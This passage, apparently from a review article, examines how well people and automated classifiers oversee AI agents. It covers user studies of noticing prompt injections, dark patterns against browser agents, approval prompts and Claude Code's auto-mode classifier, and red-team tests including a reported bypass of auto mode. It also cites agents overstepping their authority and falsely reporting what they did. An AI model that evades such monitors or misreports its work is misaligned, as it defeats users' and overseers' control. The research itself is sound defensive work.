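The alert had an advantage that a real product would lack, because the researchers knew where they had planted the attacks. A company would need software to detect them, and that software would miss some attacks and interrupt people over harmless output. People pay less attention to warnings they see often. A detector reliable enough to avoid these errors could often block the action without asking anyone. Even with the alert's advantage, participants reported nothing unusual in three quarters of attempts.

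The questionnaire may have made people more suspicious than usual. Its question about whether the cover letters had seemed unusual was followed by a statement that one of them contained manipulated content. Anyone who read this before reporting on their next task had a good idea of what the researchers were looking for. People may therefore notice manipulation less often in everyday use.

The same problem affects what Li and colleagues call the "awareness-action gap". Participants rated the severity of the medical attack at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it in only 7.3% of attempts. If the medical questionnaire followed the same order as the cover-letter one, participants gave that rating after learning about the attack, so it wouldn't show that they had recognised the risk while working. The main results also cover what people noticed, but not how many hired the wrong candidate or booked the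 overpriced ride.

### Where the alert helped

The benefit of the alert varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Noticed with the opening notice | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing a ride | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain this by the effort of checking. Someone who doubts a source can try to open it, and a reader can see the word "Universität" in an English letter. To check the fare, people have to look it up with the other company. In the email task, the agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, leaving little to check. The explanation fits Vicente and Matute's finding that a warning helped when people could easily see the right answer for themselves.

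Only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, though, so 15% means three people, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The alert clearly helped in the web research task, but in the email task it may have helped a good deal or not at all. The researchers also came up with their explanation after seeing the results and did not measure how hard each check was.

### Why some people trusted the agent more

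People who missed the attacks often reported more trust in AI afterwards if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert had improved "my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. Warnings may well make a system safer, but only if users act on them, and these participants had missed the problem the warning was about.

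In the alert group, people who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than people who noticed it (3.96). Li and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that users value the interruption, but the figures can't show that because everyone in the comparison had the alert. They do suggest that a company judging its warnings by customer satisfaction would get its highest ratings from people who missed the attack despite being warned.

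### Confidence, expertise and scepticism

Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants said they trusted AI at least moderately to complete tasks accurately. About three quarters said they often double-checked its output, and about as many were confident that they could spot problems. Neither answer clearly predicted who noticed an attack. People who said they often checked noticed something in 8.3% of attempts, compared with 8.2% for everyone else. Confident people noticed something in 8.0% of attempts, compared with 8.9% for less confident people.

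Li and colleagues argue that a sceptical "security mindset" protects people better than technical knowledge. Participants noticed something in 19.6% of tasks where they said they had relied on their own judgement, compared with about 11% where they hadn't. The rate was 23.2% when they said they didn't trust the agent's work and 7.0% when they said they did. But participants answered these questions after the task. Someone who has just spotted a strange word in a letter will naturally report less trust in the agent's work, so the scepticism may have come from noticing the attack.

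Measuring trust before the tasks avoids this problem, but the results conflict. People who noticed at least one attack had started with slightly less trust than those who noticed none (3.68 versus 3.96 out of 5). When the researchers compared task attempts instead of people, initial trust made no difference.

The paper also claims that experts did worse. With the opening notice, IT and coding professionals noticed something in 6.8% of attempts (about 14 of 207), compared with 9.6% (about 33 of 342) for other users. The paper doesn't test this difference for significance, but a standard test gives roughly a one in four chance of a gap at least this large if expertise made no difference. Experts noticed less often under all three warnings, but even with all the data combined, the difference could be chance. The groups' tasks also differed, because the researchers gave the coding and medical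 tasks to people with relevant backgrounds.

The result for education is statistically stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of attempts, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. This difference may also partly reflect who got which task. The study gives good reason to doubt that expertise protects people from these attacks, but it doesn't show that expertise makes them more vulnerable.

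### Simulated attacks as training

Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people could experience an attack without harm. Over 90% of the people who noticed an attack with the reminder or alert said they would be more cautious, but that figure leaves out those who noticed nothing, who need the training most. It is also easy to promise caution at the end of a study, right after learning about several attacks.

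The idea is still plausible. The researchers explained the attacks to everyone afterwards, so people who had missed them may have learned something. Tensor Trust players also improved their defences after a breach.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

HAT-Lab participants mostly judged an agent's finished work. Some browser agents also let users watch and intervene, which gives them a chance to stop a mistake before it does harm. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this kind of oversight on shopping, social media and video websites with dark patterns. These are designs that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to data sharing. Dark patterns are less hidden than most prompt injections because they have to work on human visitors.

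The 22 participants each did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight done by Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. To supervise, they watched a recording of the agent at work, which they could pause, let continue to show approval, or skip the rest of to show disagreement.

Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in only ten. In four, everyone avoided the manipulation whether they worked alone or supervised an agent, and in two, supervisors did slightly worse. Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when supervising. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so the figures for single tasks are rough.

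The study compared supervisors with people working alone, so it doesn't measure how much supervisors added to what the agent would have achieved without them. In an earlier test, Operator had avoided eleven of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask its user about the other five, so supervisors started with a big advantage on the eleven. The other five are better evidence about approval prompts, because the agent left the decision to the person.

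| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

On these five, supervisors avoided the manipulation in just over half of cases on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervision would still be a weak last line of defence.

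Some of the improvement came from general caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and Tang and colleagues counted this as avoiding the manipulation. Users who stop at the first surprise are safer, but they will also stop some harmless tasks. The study could not measure how often, because all the websites were manipulative.

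Supervising also made people slightly less aware of the manipulation. When supervising the agent, they reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Many looked only at what the agent had selected, and one said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones". The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

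### Checking the work afterwards

People who use an agent to save time may prefer to leave it running and check the result later, and most agents provide a log for this purpose. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people can find mistakes by checking afterwards. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a browser and shows its steps with screenshots. The agent made the mistakes itself, with no attacker involved.

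In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company supervised several tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. One person read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

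The researchers then showed 12 more employees different summaries of the agent's work. The employees found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked "reasonable", although the agent had made its mistake within one of the steps.

For the final study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Another 12 employees each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary log for four and the new display for the other four. They were right 72.9% of the time with the log and 77.1% with the new display.

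This small improvement came from people accepting more right answers. They rejected two when using the log and none with the new display. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, an over-reliance of about 0.46. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. People also seemed to find errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, though with so few people this could be chance.

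The requirement marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers took them from the agent's own report, so the display showed a green tick whenever the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. An attacker who can control an agent's actions might also be able to control what it reports about them, so a display meant to protect against attacks would need information from outside the model, such as the mail software's record of what was sent from the account.

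*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar false confidence among 36 people doing programming tasks. Their agent's output was sometimes right, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no obvious sign. People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't expose the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

These studies asked people to look for mistakes, which they may not do in everyday life. One Magentic-UI participant said they can "shut [their] brain off when using these systems". Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners, several of whom skip the reasoning an agent displays or give up on it because there is too much. One felt that following it closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". In the survey, 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. That is sensible, but a prompt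 injection can also arrive during a routine job such as summarising email.

Experience may also lead people to overestimate how easily they would notice a failure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked users about failures such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. People who reported experiencing a failure rated it as more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible. But people can only report failures they noticed, and some of the second group may have experienced the same failure without realising it.

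### Deciding before the agent acts

An approval prompt gives the user one action to judge before it happens, which should be easier than finding an error in a long log. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 US adults from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent, which no attacker had compromised, through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went further, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

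One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. All the prompts described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

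| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model reviewed first (44) | Set their own rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Unlike HAT-Lab, this experiment included harmless actions, so it can show whether people recognized overstepping actions or were just suspicious of everything. People who had to approve or refuse each action let through 40% of the overstepping actions and refused only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they could clearly tell many of them apart. This is a much better result than in HAT-Lab, probably because participants could read a plain sentence describing each action before it happened. They also had nothing else to do, and more than a third of the actions were overstepping, which would keep most people alert.

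The model reviewer referred all seven overstepping actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. In this case, catching every problem did not stop many of them from going ahead, because the user made the final decision.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been happy to have the $12 travel insurance it suggested, since they weren't spending their own money. But 35% of those who approved every action also let the agent read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

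Setting rules in advance gave less protection, largely because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the prompts appeared, they approved 67% of the overstepping actions, a higher rate than in either of the other groups. The rate was higher partly because people who had chosen "never" for private messages, for example, were not asked about them. That can't be the full explanation, because the final share of actions blocked was also lower. Perhaps making the rules had reassured people, as warnings reassured some HAT-Lab participants, but the experiment did not test this.

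Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The rules group's disadvantage was statistically reliable only compared with the people who approved every action. Participants in all three groups reported a similar sense of control, so asking them how safe they felt would not have revealed the difference.

A firmer rule doesn't entirely solve the problem, because software has to recognise which actions the rule covers. In a separate test, Yan applied "never" rules to a varied set of tools, and the prototype failed to block 14% of those it should have. None of these tests included an attacker trying to make an action look harmless. An experiment in which 1,053 people faced a dangerous command comes closer.

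### What people want to be asked about

People mostly want a say in decisions that cost money or are hard to undo. Tang and colleagues' interviewees were happy to let an agent fill in forms and search through settings, but they wanted to make purchases and other important decisions themselves. They also wanted the agent to ask when there were several reasonable options, and one suggested it present its top three and let the user pick. Asking would help with ordinary errors, where the agent has misjudged what the user wants, but attackers have no reason to offer a choice.

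In HAT-Lab, 61.1% of participants wanted real-time warnings about risky output and 51.8% wanted to confirm sensitive actions such as sending email. Only 31.7% wanted agents to keep permissions and data separate between applications. This separation doesn't depend on users noticing a problem, and it might have kept the details of the heart surgery out of the flight booking. Participants may have preferred warnings because warnings are easier to picture.

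*PrivWeb* tests an add-on that asks users for permission less often. It pauses a web agent to ask only when highly sensitive information is involved. It hides less sensitive details from the agent by default, and users can change this without being interrupted. In a laboratory study, 14 people felt their privacy was at less risk than with versions that gave them no control, and they found the add-on no more effort to use. These are impressions from a session without attacks. The add-on also depends on recognising sensitive information, which it did with an average accuracy of 75.4%.

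Most of these people would want to confirm an action like sending tax documents to a stranger, as in the inbox example. Yan's results suggest that many would refuse if the prompt named the documents and the recipient, but that fewer would refuse if it only asked whether the agent could send an email.

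## Approval prompts in coding agents: usage records and a controlled test

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts in one sitting. A developer using a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts about their own files in a day. The company that makes the agent can count the answers. Anthropic has published detailed figures on these answers for its coding agent, Claude Code, along with a controlled test of whether people catch a dangerous request.

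### How Claude Code decides when to ask

Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. In Manual mode, the default for most subscribers until August 2026, it asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. Users can alter this in several ways:

- An *allow rule* lets the agent take a certain kind of action without asking, such as running one program that tidies code. Users can write such rules themselves or click "don't ask again" on a prompt.
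- A *deny rule* blocks a certain kind of action in every mode, according to Anthropic's documentation.
- *Bypass mode* approves everything that no deny rule blocks.
- A *sandbox* isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer. It is safe, but users have to configure it again whenever the agent needs a new capability.
- *Auto mode* hands the approvals to automated action review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how this last option works.

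1. Software scans the text that tools return, such as a web page, before the agent's model receives it. If the text looks like an injection, the software adds a warning.
2. When the model proposes an action, Claude Code checks whether its rules already cover it. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without further review.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model, the classifier. It gives a quick yes or no. If the quick answer is to block the action, it considers the case again with written reasoning.
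4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so the text of an attacker's email doesn't reach it directly. In the inbox example, the classifier would compare the user's request for a summary with the agent's proposal to send tax documents to an unfamiliar address, and the two don't match, whatever the email said. But the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks one by its name, the classifier can't verify that the job was the user's.

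Auto mode also deals with ordinary errors. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier stopped the agent when it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account.

### How users answer

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

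The rise from 93% to 97% may have causes other than people becoming less careful. The agent's models improved between the two reports, so they may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Some users had moved to auto mode, and those who stayed with manual prompts may have had different habits from those who switched. Neither post explains whether a heavy user with thousands of prompts counts for more than someone with ten.

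Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because such a program can do almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had in effect switched off the prompts for commands. Otherwise, about half had, or some 24% of active users.

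A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. This figure doesn't separate sessions on a developer's main computer from those in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, where bypass mode can be reasonable. Another figure, that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, is less informative because it includes anyone who clicked it once for a harmless command.

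Because of these settings, the 97% covers only the prompts that users still received. It excludes users who found the prompts tiresome and switched them off.

Users responded very differently when Claude Code showed them a plan, rejecting it 39% of the time, so they don't approve every dialog by reflex. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is only weak evidence that they would recognise a dangerous one.

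Another usage study suggests why people engage more with plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to around ten actions. A permission prompt asks the user to approve one of these actions, a kind of decision that users mostly leave to the agent.

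### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of all prompts, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Prompts approved | Chance of catching the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% |
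| Refuses 30 prompts at random | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses the dangerous prompt and 29 harmless ones | 97% | 100% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate as Claude Code's users, but one is nearly useless and the other never approves a dangerous action. Anthropic's 97% approval rate could come from either kind of reviewer or a mixture of both. To find out, a researcher has to know which prompts were dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant a dangerous one.

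### One dangerous command

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

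The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
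|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode's classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. People have information that the classifier lacks, but these results don't suggest that they catch what it misses. Perhaps the commands it allowed also looked less alarming to the testers.

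The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with auto mode running, but Anthropic didn't test people and auto mode together. People might do better because they would face fewer prompts, or worse if they assumed that the classifier had already checked everything.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. The testers' decline fits the earlier evidence of habituation to security warnings, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people instead of tracking the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't state whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest from the start.

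Even so, the testers' 5% catch rate after 50 prompts was hardly better than refusing prompts at random. Users refuse about 3% of all prompts in ordinary work, and someone who refused 3% at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones.

Yan's participants did far better, but their prompts were in plain language and often described overstepping actions. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among routine ones, and shell commands can be hard to read. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the readability of the prompts or the frequency of bad actions mattered more.

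With so many testers, the margin of sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two points either way. A more serious doubt is whether the figure applies to developers at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, or keener to finish the task. The post calls them paid professional testers, but the caption on its chart, which Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, calls them paid developers. It is hard to judge how closely they resemble Claude Code's users without knowing more about them, or about the commands they saw.

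Anthropic also designed and published the test and sells the product that did well in it. It has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and in the same post it advertises that customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes for review. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

The most important missing number is how often the testers and auto mode blocked harmless commands, because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In trust-calibration terms, the testers' over-reliance was 0.86 (they approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands), but their under-reliance is unknown.

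### Harm in real sessions

The testers were working on someone else's code, so evidence from real projects would be a useful check. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

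Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more chances for serious harm, and they would look worse even if manual review worked well.

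The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then 10,000 sessions of each kind would include 100 flagged manual sessions, about 6 of them harmful, and 300 flagged auto mode sessions, about 7 of them harmful. Auto mode would then have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates, which could equally favour auto mode.

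The grading model had to judge what the user had asked for, and Anthropic's classifier makes most of its mistakes on that judgment. If the grading model misread users' wishes in the same way, it might have missed some of the harm that auto mode allowed. The post reports no human check of the grades.

### Mistakes in automated review

The March post reports how often auto mode wrongly blocked actions and how often it wrongly allowed them, but from different sets of actions. In 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at Anthropic, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. Auto mode also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

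In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. A person who remembers what they meant is less likely to make that mistake. The March post therefore warns that someone who carefully approves every action would arguably lose protection by switching to auto mode. The August figures suggest that few people are this careful, but they are averages, so some users may be.

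Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most blocks could be false alarms, because dangerous actions are rare too. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 89% of them, then in 10,000 actions it will stop about nine dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so roughly four out of five blocks would be false alarms. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different tests and different versions of auto mode. False alarms are less disruptive here than with approval prompts, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job and the user may never notice.

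The share of sessions with a block doesn't show whether the blocks were justified, because false blocks add up over a session. Roughly 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier reviewed 26 harmless actions would also have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Some of Gusto's blocks were no doubt justified, and one engineer there found that they made sense.

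Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of these attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, the 7% isn't an estimate of how often the classifier fails in normal use.

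### The prompt injection test

The dangerous command in the tester study and most of the harm in the flagged sessions could have occurred without an attacker. To test prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation from Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios in which planted text tried to make a coding agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data or paying a fraudster, and ran each ten times. Anthropic did not see the scenarios in advance.

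| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automated review | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The second row shows that hardly any attacks succeeded against the Claude models even when nothing reviewed their actions. If the 0.09% is an average over the three Claude models tested, with 720 attempts each, it represents two successful attacks out of 2,160. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, and the evaluation can't show how well it would protect a more vulnerable model. The results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are more informative on this point. Automated review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by about 70%.

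The zero also needs some caution, because ten runs of the same scenario are not independent evidence. If each of the 72 scenarios counts once, the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 4% on similar scenarios. Trajectory Labs also developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models it tested. A persistent attacker would adapt them, and adapting attacks made a large difference in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment.

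Comparisons between the companies are even less certain. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs and left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of its automated review shortly before the post appeared.

This evaluation had no human reviewers, and Anthropic reports no human comparison for Apollo's tests either. The published figures behind Anthropic's claim that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure therefore come only from the tester study and the flagged sessions. No one knows how often users would catch an injected action at an approval prompt in Claude Code.

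Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection in coding agents, responded to Anthropic's post the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He fully accepted that automated review is better than asking people to approve actions every few steps. But he noted that auto mode had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Trajectory Labs is a separate company, but Anthropic paid for the work and published the results. Trajectory Labs describes itself in a job advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, as a start-up that works with leading AI companies, so it depends on customers like Anthropic.

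Willison preferred to keep agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he could get past auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison agreed with him that unattended agents belong in a sandbox, but added a few days later that the attack was not a prompt injection in the usual sense.

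### What experienced users do

People's habits also change as they get used to an agent. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study of this that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with all actions automatically approved in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and the share grew with experience. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one message from the user and the work that follows), compared with 5% for new users.

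News reports interpreted this differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* emphasised that experienced users interrupt more often, whereas The Decoder wrote that they don't intervene much more. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but even experienced users did not interrupt the agent in about nine turns out of ten.

One explanation is that experienced users replace one kind of supervision with another. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once they switch off the prompts, they can only step in by interrupting. If so, they may be supervising more efficiently, by ignoring routine actions and stepping in when something looks wrong.

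The records can't show that these interruptions prevent harm. A user might stop the agent because it is slow, has misunderstood the task, or needs more information. Users also have to notice a problem in time to interrupt. The records also can't show that experience itself changes people, since those who disliked or distrusted the agent may have given up before they became experienced. Anthropic adds that some users may simply have been adjusting the product to their preferences, because the default at the time required them to approve every action by hand.

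The later study of 400,000 sessions found a similar pattern for knowledge of the task. Each message set off about five actions when the person seemed to be a novice and about twelve when they seemed to be an expert. So experts, who are best able to judge the agent's actions, may also have the most to review.

### Records from OpenAI and Cursor

The same problem with approval prompts appears in OpenAI's Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Codex users turned off the restrictions altogether and others approved commands they didn't fully understand. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had written rules that allowed every command beginning with "python", similar to the broad rules in Claude Code.

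Codex normally works inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions outside it. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review sends these approval requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

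The automated reviewer therefore approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users do. The same reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is inattentive.

OpenAI's approval figure also has a weakness, because it treats users' approvals as correct. To measure whether the reviewer would get in people's way, Trębacz and colleagues checked how often it approved requests that users had already approved, and found that it approved 99.1% of them. But they warn in the same post that people approve things out of fatigue. If a user had approved a dangerous command, the reviewer would have scored better by approving it too.

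The reviewer refused 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It refused 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. These figures don't contradict the 5.83% that Trajectory Labs found, because OpenAI measured how often the reviewer refused a harmful request it was shown, while Trajectory Labs measured how often a whole attack succeeded, with a different model and different attacks. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that their own testers had found ways to mislead it.

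Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, introduced a similar system in 2026. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption of the user. The classifier reviews only a small share of all actions, because rules and sandboxing already cover many of them. Cursor tested it on 6,122 actions from its own developers' sessions and on artificial dangerous actions, but the post doesn't report how many of either it judged correctly, so readers can't tell whether the 4% reflects excellent judgement or mostly false alarms.

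Neither OpenAI nor Cursor reports how well people did on the same actions, so only Anthropic's figures compare automated review with human approval directly.

### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic launched auto mode as an option in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that it was available only on Team plans and that an administrator had to approve it first. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with exceptions such as a configuration for US health-privacy rules. Cursor had also made its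 own version the default for new users.

Users can still return to manual approval, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed also make exceptions for messages to other people. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't want the agent to communicate with people for him. With that rule, the user in the inbox example would see a prompt before the agent sent the tax documents.

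In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. It said the tests had helped it strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published data come only from Claude Code. Many users of the other apps are not developers, and the actions they delegate, such as answering email, differ from the commands tested.

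## Product documents and incident reports: what consumer agents ask of their users

Developers who use Claude Code can usually read the commands it proposes, but people who can't read them also use agents for email, shopping and office work. The help pages for these products are a good record of what companies expect those people to do, though they don't show whether anyone reads or follows the advice.

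The advice also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI wrote much of its guidance for the agent in its Atlas browser, which it scheduled to shut down on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to a ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension instead. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* also describes a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, and Claude Cowork, an agent for files and office work launched in January 2026.

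The table sorts the two companies' main safety measures by what they demand of the user.

| Demand on the user | ChatGPT's agents | Claude in Chrome and Cowork |
|---|---|---|
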